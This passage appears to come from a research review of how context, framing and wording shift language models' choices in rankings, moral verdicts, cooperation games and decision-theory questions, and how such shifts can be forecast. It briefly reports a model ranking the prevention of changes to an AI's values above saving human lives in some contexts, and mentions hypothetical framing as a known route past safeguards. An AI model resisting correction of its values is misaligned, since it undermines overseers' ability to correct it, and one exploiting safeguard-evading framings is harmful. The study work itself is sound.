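For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of contexts, a total of 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 comparisons. The difference was significant in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This may be an underestimate, because the test adds up shifts over all pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

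They compared this with paraphrasing and temperature on one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The temperature figure matches the expected rate of false alarms. The paraphrase figure rests on only 30 comparisons, so the true rate could be between about 2% and 27%. Context therefore probably matters more than paraphrase for this model, but the table counts significant results and doesn't measure how large the shifts were. Llama-3.3-70B was also the most context-sensitive of the four open models. Choices within a given context mostly stayed the same when the prompt was reworded, which is a more useful result for prediction.

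A vlogger and a reporter could reasonably disagree about which country has better vibes, but not about which has higher life expectancy. Overall, context changed the choices in 40% of comparisons on matters of taste and 31% on factual traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed this pattern, with significant shifts in 14 of 20 comparisons on factual traits and 19 of 40 on matters of taste. It accounts for nearly half of all the factual shifts. The factual shifts were probably between countries with similar records, since the gap between richer and poorer countries hardly changed on these traits.

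### Shifts in the same direction

An earlier audit found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, and treated this as a built-in bias. Trhlik and colleagues measured the same bias in each context as the difference between the average ranks of northern and southern countries. On matters of taste, the bias moved across contexts by an average of 1.9 places out of 15. Compared with its own average over the five contexts, every model moved towards the Global South when writing a vlog and towards the Global North in the neutral context.

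If each model's direction were random, all five would agree in a given context one time in 16, and in at least two of the five contexts a little under 5% of the time. The shared direction is therefore fairly good evidence of a regular effect. Someone who had studied four of these models could have guessed which way the fifth would shift in the vlog context, which was not possible with formats or option letters.

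The rule predicts the direction of an average over 56 pairs of northern and southern countries, but it is much less helpful for any one pair. Context also reordered the countries within each group, and no simple rule describes how. Each context also combined several features. A vlog script, for example, is informal, addresses the public and uses the first person. Five contexts are too few to tell which of these features matters, and an observer would need to know that to predict the model's choices in a legal brief or a wedding speech.

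Trhlik and colleagues describe the effects of context as "structured, not stochastic". The shifts are larger than sampling noise, but so are those of the patchwork model. Only the shared directions and similar patterns, such as the larger shifts in comparisons involving Reddit, suggest a structure that an observer could learn. The researchers also propose that each context might activate a distinct system of judgement that the model learned from a different part of its training data. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that the model may instead be inferring what the user expects. In that case, a model writing a vlog chooses what a vlogger would, which may be appropriate.

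### Exchange rates between outcomes

The second experiment repeated the utility fitting of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to the model itself. The rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least one pair of contexts. Outcomes involving animals and human lives moved most, and world events such as nuclear war moved least.

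Some of the changes concern choices that safety researchers care about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing changes to an AI's values with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. It ranked preventing the value changes higher for six regions when writing a school essay, two when writing a vlog, and none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratios of two outcomes' utilities. If saving a life has a utility of 2 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1, the exchange rate is two payments per life. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the highest exchange rate across the five contexts by the lowest. The median of this quotient averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

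This figure compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so even random errors in the utilities would push it above 1. For a typical pair of contexts, the exchange rate differed by a factor of about 1.55. The exchange rate also depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which Trhlik and colleagues set at an outcome called "no change". If a model's preference for "no change" rises by 0.5 and nothing else changes, the utility of the life falls from 2 to 1.5 and that of the money from 1 to 0.5. The exchange rate then rises from 2 to 3, although the model's preference between lives and money is the same as before. A change in the preference for this one outcome could therefore shift many exchange rates at once.

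Forced choices may also make context look more important than it is in ordinary writing. Nine models wrote free texts in five contexts, and a program scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The median difference from the baseline was only 0.3 percentage points.

### Changes of tone

A much smaller test in 2026 found far less regularity. In a five-day project for a training course, researchers took seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini rewrote them in 26 ways, from adding typos to changing the sentiment, and 14 models answered. In the sycophancy test, the rewrites changed most models' scores by more than repeated runs did, but the effects differed from model to model and from test to test. The one exception was hypothetical framing, which made models more sycophantic. It affected weaker models more,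 though a few old Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

With so few prompts, the test could have missed quite large regular effects. The honesty and persuasion tests used two base prompts each and ran every rewrite four times, so each model gave eight yes-or-no results per rewrite. If the true rate is near 50%, eight results have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Many scores were close to 0% or 100%, where the margin is smaller but a score has little room to move in one direction. By comparison, Trhlik and colleagues collected 40 choices per trait and context for each of 105 pairs of countries.

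The exception, hypothetical framing, may be a false positive. The 26 rewrites and three tests produced 78 average effects, and about four would pass a 5% significance test by chance if none of the rewrites had a real effect. Earlier researchers had used hypothetical framing to get past models' safeguards, which gives the finding some outside support. The results are therefore weak evidence both that most changes of tone have no regular effect and that hypothetical framing does.

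### Framing that favours the other option

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, studied three kinds of framing at a much larger scale. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains about 24,000 decisions between two options, on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They first recorded each model's choice, then rewrote the prompt to favour the option it had rejected:

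- Value framing retold the scenario in terms of values that support the rejected option.
- Time framing described the rejected option's effects as immediate and the chosen option's as long-term.
- Vivid framing made the rejected option more concrete, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed, with the percentage for a plain paraphrase in brackets.

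| Framing | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vivid | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Value framing changed about twice as many decisions as paraphrasing, while vivid framing changed no more than paraphrasing did. Every framing was meant to steer the model away from its first choice, so even a change caused by incidental wording would count as a success for the framing. Only the excess over the paraphrase rate suggests that the framing itself steered decisions. A stronger test would also include framings that favour the first choice. If framing steers decisions in the intended direction, the model should change its decision less often under these framings than under a paraphrase.

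The effect of time framing depended heavily on the subject. In medical triage, Llama-3.1-8B changed 79% of its decisions under time framing and 42% under a paraphrase. In moral dilemmas, it changed 12% under time framing and 16% under a paraphrase, so someone who had inferred from triage that models favour immediate benefits would have made wrong predictions there. Mistral showed the same contrast. Only Qwen changed more decisions under time framing than under a paraphrase in all four subjects.

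It is also doubtful that the rewrites left the facts unchanged, as Hwang and colleagues intended. In their example of value framing, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A careful human moderator might well treat the two differently. Likewise, it matters in triage whether a treatment works now or in several months. Some of the changed decisions may therefore be reasonable responses to new information.

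When told to evaluate the situation objectively, the models changed between 51% and 53% of their decisions, averaged over the three framings. Two unrelated coin tosses would differ about as often, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the choices more than it steadied them.

### Retelling a moral dispute

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model then edited the posts. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Viewpoint edits retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person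 and dropped the forum's jargon.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first column gives the percentage of unedited posts on which three runs did not all agree.

| Model | Three runs disagree | Surface | Persuasion | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 |
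| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| All | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do no more than sampling noise. But the two kinds of figure aren't comparable. The first column counts a post if any of three runs differs from the others, while the other columns compare a single run with the majority verdict of three. If a post has two competing verdicts, a fair estimate of the noise is between one third and two thirds of the first column. For GPT-4.1, this is at most 2.6%, well below the 7.3% for surface edits. Surface edits therefore had some effect in at least three of the four models. The effect of viewpoint is much larger on any reckoning.

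Changing the story's viewpoint shifted verdicts in a particular direction. The models blamed one person less often, and both or neither more often. Perhaps a story in the third person reads less like one side of an argument, in which case a more balanced verdict is reasonable. Persuasion also had small but regular effects. Saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Self-defence backfired, raising it by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

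Changes in how the researchers asked for the verdict also had large effects. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%, ranging from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. Using a prompt that contained only the story changed 55%. Part of that 55% is probably labelling error, because another model had to extract a verdict from free-form advice, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66% of cases.

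van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than any edit to the story. The comparison is uneven, because they tested it on a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. A sample with fewer of them would show more changes whatever the researchers altered.

The direction of these changes was clearer than their relative size. In 1,715 cases, the new ways of asking led the model to clear a narrator it had initially blamed, and in only 395 they led it to blame one it had initially cleared. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of blamed and cleared narrators, so a change of format was much more likely to help a blamed narrator than to hurt a cleared one.

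Running the original prompt a dozen times also helps to predict which verdicts will change when the prompt is edited. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 unedited posts 15 times each and measured how widely the verdicts varied over the last 14 runs. They then checked how often edits changed the verdict from the first run, so the two measurements used separate data. Posts with more varied verdicts changed more often under editing, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. As with option order, the verdicts in close cases change most easily.

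## Cooperation games described in different words

Rewording a moral dispute may change the question, so a different verdict can be reasonable. Games reduce this problem because their stakes are stated in numbers. An experimenter can change the story, the names of the moves or the relationship between the players without changing the payoffs. In 2004, the psychologist Varda Liberman and colleagues found that people played the same game differently depending on whether its description evoked Wall Street or a community.

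In these games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The ranking of the four payoffs determines the game. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024), Lorè and Heydari made four games by assigning the values 10, 5, 3 and 2 to the payoffs in different ways.

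| Game | R | T | P | S | Best move for a self-interested player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | defect, whatever the other does |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | the opposite of the other's move |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | the same as the other's move |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | cooperate, whatever the other does |

They set each game in five contexts: a diplomatic summit, a meeting of two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental policy, a talk between colleagues who both want a promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 played each of the 20 combinations of game and context 300 times. The moves were always called "C" and "D", the standard abbreviations in game theory. Some later experiments avoid this hint. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example,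 the moves are "blue" and "yellow" and the prompt doesn't name the game.

GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and mostly defected in the other two games, but it always cooperated with a friend. An observer could therefore predict most of its moves by expecting cooperation if R is larger than T or if the other player is a friend. The result with friends may only show that GPT-4 follows instructions. The goal in the other four prompts was profit, promotion or some other advantage, while the goal in the friends prompt was to choose what was best for the friendship and the model's own values, so the same points stood for something different.

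Lorè and Heydari describe GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to context, but their figures suggest that neither context nor game influenced it much. They scored each game and context by how much it improved the fit of a regression. These scores add up to the fit of the whole regression, which on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.05 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for LLaMA-2 and 0.88 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 usually defected whatever the prompt, so knowing the context did little to help predict its choices.

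### Stories without numbers

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, used only the Prisoner's Dilemma but varied the story much more. They had Llama-3.3-70B write 100 stories for each combination of ten topics, three relationships (allies, enemies or neutral parties) and two settings (the real world or an imaginary one). Every story was based on the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, but they instructed the model to describe the outcomes in words. In one story, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each decide whether to attach strict conditions to loans. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B then chose between options A and B in each story, once with cooperation as A and once with cooperation as B.

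The table shows how often they cooperated in each kind of story and includes three of the ten topics. Claude's figure for enemies is calculated from its other averages.

| Kind of story | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 72% | 65% | 54% |
| Neutral parties | 61% | 53% | 49% |
| Enemies | 44% | about 48% | 40% |
| 21st-century world politics | 70% | 74% | 75% |
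| US business | 43% | 38% | 30% |
| Sporting events | 50% | 44% | 26% |

All three models cooperated most with allies and least with enemies, as most people would expect. The setting made almost no difference on average but a large difference in some combinations. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the story was set in the real world and 37% when it was set in an imaginary one. Swapping the options changed the decision in 15% of stories for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o, and the models usually cooperated less often when cooperation was option B.

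Some of these differences may come from the payoffs, because not every story describes a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one published example, two fifth-century empires enjoy "moderate growth" whether they all arm or all invest, so mutual defection leaves them no worse off than mutual cooperation. In another, two prime ministers decide whether to endorse a candidate in a US election, but the story describes no gain for the one who lets the other act alone, so a model can cooperate without giving up any stated benefit. If stories with such payoffs are more common in some topics than in others, the effect of the payoffs would look like an effect of topic.

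### What the framing tells an observer

Robinson and Burden also trained a classifier to predict each model's choices from the topic, relationship, setting and option order. They trained it on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest. Their results make it possible to compare predictions based on the payoffs alone with predictions that also use the framing.

An observer who knows only the payoffs and assumes that players are rational and selfish always predicts defection. A better-informed observer also knows how often the model cooperates on average and predicts whichever move is more common. In the next two rows of the table, the observer predicts the more common move for each relationship or for each topic, using the published cooperation rates. The last row gives the classifier's accuracy on the test decisions.

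| What the observer uses | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only, predicting defection | 41% | 45% | 52% |
| The model's average cooperation rate | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| Its rate for each relationship | 63% | 57% | 55% |
| Its rate for each topic | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Topic, relationship, setting and option order | 70% | 71% | 74% |

For GPT-4o and Claude, game theory predicts choices less accurately than a coin toss. Knowing the full framing raises accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points over using the average rate. Knowing only the relationship or only the topic helps much less, so much of the regularity must come from combinations of features, such as setting and topic in the fifth-century stories.

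How accurate would a partner need to be for cooperation to pay? The threshold derived earlier assumed that defecting saves the same amount whatever the partner does. In this game, it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. For general payoffs, the same reasoning gives

$p > \frac{(T - S)}{(T - S) + (R - P)}$

which is 5/7 here, or about 71%. Llama is slightly above the threshold, Claude is almost exactly on it and GPT-4o is slightly below. The margin of error is about two points, so only Llama's result is reasonably clear of the line.

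The formula also assumes that the partner identifies cooperation and defection equally well, but the classifier identified GPT-4o's cooperation better than its defection. The classifier's accuracy and F1 score (a measure of how well it picked out cooperation), combined with GPT-4o's average cooperation rate, imply that it predicted cooperation in about 80% of the cases where GPT-4o cooperated and 45% of those where GPT-4o defected. With a partner that cooperated whenever the classifier predicted cooperation, GPT-4o would average 2.4 points when it cooperated and 2.8 when it defected. The same calculation gives 2.2 and 2.3 for Claude, and 2.2 and 2.0 for Llama.

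Even Llama's small advantage gives it no reason to cooperate in any particular story, because the classifier, like the observer in the register model, would make the same prediction even if Llama defected.

Another classifier used a numerical summary of each story's text instead of the labels, and predicted 82% of Llama's choices. This figure probably overstates what it learned about the text. Each story appears twice, with the options swapped, and the random split put the other version of most test stories in the training set. Llama made the same decision on both versions 85% of the time, so a classifier that only recognised the other version could score almost as well. The classifier that used only labels couldn't recognise individual stories, so its results don't have this problem. A cleaner test of the text would keep both versions of each story together, in either the training set or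 the test set.

### Current models and explicit payoffs

Newer models are far easier to predict when the prompt states the payoffs and tells them to maximise points. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The eight recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o mixed the two moves. An observer who knows only the payoffs can therefore almost always predict what the recent models will do. This predictability does not help the models, because a partner that foresees defection will defect too, and each player then gets 1 point instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

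Cooperation still varies across games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different providers and generations differ in how much they cooperate. Wording still matters when the same players meet repeatedly, since a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of a cooperation game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both copies had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. The researchers ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points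 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Part of GPT-5.2's 76-percentage-point gap in cooperation between the bullet list and the paragraph came from the two copies reacting to each other. In another test, its partner was a program that always cooperated. A player then earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so its cooperation rate can be calculated from its average payoff. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, the largest possible difference, so it must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph. The same calculation gives a cooperation rate of about 73% with the bullet list. The gap between the bullet list and the paragraph was therefore about 27 percentage points with this program, compared with 76 with another copy, which could retaliate.

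These shifts are far larger than sampling noise, but they come from one persona in one game, so they don't show that bullet lists make GPT-5.2 selfish in general.

Ye and colleagues also kept the persona fixed and changed how the rules described the moves. Calling them "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation compared with the standard names, as most people would guess. A version about risk presented cooperation as the safer choice, which is misleading with these payoffs because the worst result of cooperating is 0 and the worst result of defecting is 1. Showing earlier rounds as a table or as a narrative usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

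### Similar, or not different

In their main experiment, Kundu and colleagues added a statement to the one-shot game's prompt that the other player's decision-making was, for example, 60% similar to the model's own. They varied the figure from 0% to 100% and collected ten responses at each level.

Suppose a model takes "60% similar" to mean that the other player makes the same choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise defects. If s is the similarity, cooperating is worth 2s. Defecting is worth 1, because the other player then defects either way. So cooperating is better when s is above 50%. This matches the earlier condition (h − f)b > c, with a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and s in place of h − f.

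Six of the nine models roughly followed this pattern. They always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. When Kundu and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%, behaviour hardly changed. When they made cooperation more valuable to the other player, the threshold fell to 20% in one version and about 10% in another. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%. A single formula therefore describes how three models respond to several sets of payoffs. The researchers designed the formula partly to capture these responses, so this isn't quite a held-out prediction.

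The formula doesn't account for wording. "80% similar" and "20% different" should mean the same thing, but some models responded to them differently. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much the same with either wording, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less with "different". Gemma, which had cooperated fully at 80% similarity, cooperated only when the difference was exactly 0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. Whenever wording had an effect, "different" reduced cooperation, so an observer could guess the direction of the shift for a new model but not its size.

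Claude Haiku 4.5 was also hard to predict under the original wording. It cooperated most at 80% similarity, about 70% of the time, and not at all at the highest similarity levels. Its explanations at 80% contain two incompatible arguments. In some runs it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. In others it reasoned that two similar players would both see that defection is the dominant move. When the prompt named a test that the similarity score supposedly came from, Claude cooperated more as the score rose, with no drop at high similarity.

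The test behind the similarity score hardly mattered, even when the researchers told the models that the score measured agreement between random dice rolls or coin tosses, which gives no information about how the other player will act. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so the mere mention of similarity makes these models cooperate, though it gives them no good reason to.

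### Newcomb-like problems

A game against a near-copy resembles Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

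Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes. The money is already in place, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about what the predictor did. It recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time (1/2 + c/(2b), with a cost c of $1,000 and a benefit b of $1 million). In the similarity experiment, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level and tended to argue causally, treating the other player's choice as beyond its control. The models that cooperated at high similarity mostly used evidential reasoning.

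In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about such problems. Kundu and colleagues credit them with first showing that more capable models give answers more favourable to evidential theory, and report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues, an observer can roughly predict which way a new model will lean before testing it. But a model that leans towards one theory overall may not follow it from one question to the next.

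Emery Cooper, one of the creators of the question set, examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory. Excluding some that are poor measures of a model's views, there were 17. Opus might have been consistently following a related theory instead, but the leading candidate, functional decision theory, would not explain most of these answers. It tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of every copy or simulation of its own reasoning. By Cooper's count, it agrees with evidential theory on 13 of the 17 questions. The theories differ on two because evidential theory takes account of what the agent has since learned, and on another because the question mentions evidential theory by name. The last case is unclear.

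Switching to functional theory doesn't help with most of the exceptions. This is a small test of the coarse-categories reply, since a finer distinction between theories might have made the answers regular. It mostly didn't, though some other distinction still could. One of the 13 questions resembles a case in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Under a crude version of evidential theory, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. In a more careful version, the agent already knows about its own desire, so smoking provides no further evidence and there is no reason to abstain. Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, consistent with the crude version.

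Cooper set aside another 16 questions because an answer could count against evidential theory without reflecting a view about it. In one example, which appears in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, an AI assistant notices that a training program will produce an agent that behaves more as causal than as evidential theory recommends. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Opus said no in all four runs. That counts as the causal answer, although someone who rejects causal theory might also see no duty to give a warning. Four identical answers to one wording also don't show that Opus would give the same answer to a paraphrase. Gemma, for example, cooperated at 80% similarity but not at 20% difference, so anyone who inferred an evidential outlook from the first result would have wrongly predicted the second.

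## Predicting behaviour on prompts not yet seen

The most direct test of whether a model's behaviour follows a learnable rule is to predict its responses to new prompts and then run them. A share of variance measures how much of an effect recurs, but doesn't show that anyone can use the effect to make predictions. The predictions can come from any rule, even one nobody can put into words, so the test doesn't depend on researchers having thought of the right feature. Chawla and colleagues predicted choices between pairs of items, and Zheng and colleagues predicted how option letters bias answers, but each group tried only one kind of rule on one kind of prompt.

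A forecaster can also start with a model's response to one prompt and try to predict how an edit to that prompt would affect the response. The edit might remove the user's stated opinion or rename a variable. This kind of forecast is called a counterfactual prediction.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right. It can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other, because someone who always forecasts the common outcome will usually be right.

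AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen true case a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that each of six edits will change a model's behaviour. The three edits that do change it had estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three that don't had estimates of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If any estimate above 0.5 counts as a forecast of change, four of the six forecasts are right, so accuracy is 67%. There are nine ways to pair an edit that changed behaviour with one that didn't, and the edit that changed behaviour has the higher estimate in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.78. If the forecaster halved every estimate, the AUROC would stay the same, but all six estimates would fall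 below 0.5 and accuracy would drop to 50%. AUROC measures how well the forecaster separates the two groups of edits, while accuracy also depends on the threshold.

### Forecasting which rewordings succeed

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether it is possible to forecast if a model will correctly answer a particular wording of a question. They took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo, wrote nine rewordings of each question. With the originals, these formed a dataset of 114,690 prompts called PromptSET. The researchers ran the models on every prompt, then used 70% of the questions to train forecasters and the rest to test them.

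They tried asking a model whether it could answer the prompt, training a text classifier on the prompts and results, and borrowing methods that search engines use to guess whether a query will find good documents. Some of these search methods only measure how specific the query is. The table shows the accuracy of each method. The ranges cover the two sets of results for each collection and, for specificity, four different measures.

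| Forecasting method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama | 47–49% | 17% |
| Asking Mistral | 50–52% | 37% |
| Specificity of the prompt | 48–51% | 53–57% |
| Trained text classifier | 66% | 53% |
| Trained search-query predictor | 65–66% | 71% |
| Always forecasting a wrong answer | 52–55% | 89% |

The last row is a baseline that always forecasts a wrong answer, and Razavi and colleagues did not test it. Their published accuracy, precision and recall figures together imply that the models answered between 45% and 48% of TriviaQA prompts correctly, but only 11% of HotpotQA prompts. On TriviaQA, the trained methods beat the baseline by between 10 and 14 percentage points, but on HotpotQA every method did worse than the baseline. The text classifier's HotpotQA figures are inconsistent. It identified less than 4% of the correct answers, so it must nearly always have forecast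 failure, which would have been right far more often than the reported 53%.

Even that gain may have little to do with wording, because all ten versions of a question share its subject and a forecaster can do fairly well by recognising easy questions. A sharper test would take two versions of the same question, only one of which the model answered correctly, and have the forecaster identify that one. Some rewordings also changed the question. "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became a question about a "geographical location", and the reply "Sudan's confluence" was marked wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum. With one answer per prompt, some of the differences between versions may also be sampling noise, which nobody can forecast.

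### Finding the cause of odd behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a much broader test from real conversations. Their program, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviour in a target model and edits the prompt to discover what causes it. It works in four steps:

1. Sampling: the target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat, 30 times each.
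2. Screening: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Investigation: Opus tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a second model applies the fixed question to every response.
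4. Verification: a judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Only investigations with an average of at least 8 out of 10 enter the test.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after Opus renamed the two parameters "a" and "b".

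The error rate was 57% when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", 20% with "range" and "offset", and about 10% with "multiplier" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and a comment explaining what the parameters did only lowered the error rate to 73%. The more strongly the names suggest limits, the more often Gemma makes errors. An observer could use this pattern to guess what would happen with "ceiling" and "floor", although all these edits concern a single function.

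Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to four claims that a specific edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they describe edits that Opus had thought worth trying. A forecaster sees the original conversation, the behaviour's usual rate and the proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Because the claims are about rates, the forecaster does not have to predict a single random response.

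### Reading the text and reading the activations

Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 on 1,294 claims about Gemma. It correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. Both rates are above the two-thirds accuracy that a partner needed in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, but they were measured on a selected set of large effects, not on everyday prompts.

The researchers then tested whether forecasters do better with tools that read the target's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They tried three tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder uses ordinary sentences to describe the activations at a chosen word. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features with short labels. The table gives the AUROC of three forecasters with and without each tool.

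| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any forecaster's predictions, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More tool calls, better instructions and a different target model didn't change the result.

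The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions did so for only 3 of 479 true claims. They could also mislead. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", that the user hadn't mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, so Opus wrongly forecast that changing the default would have no effect. Overall, the descriptions made Opus more likely to forecast no change, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

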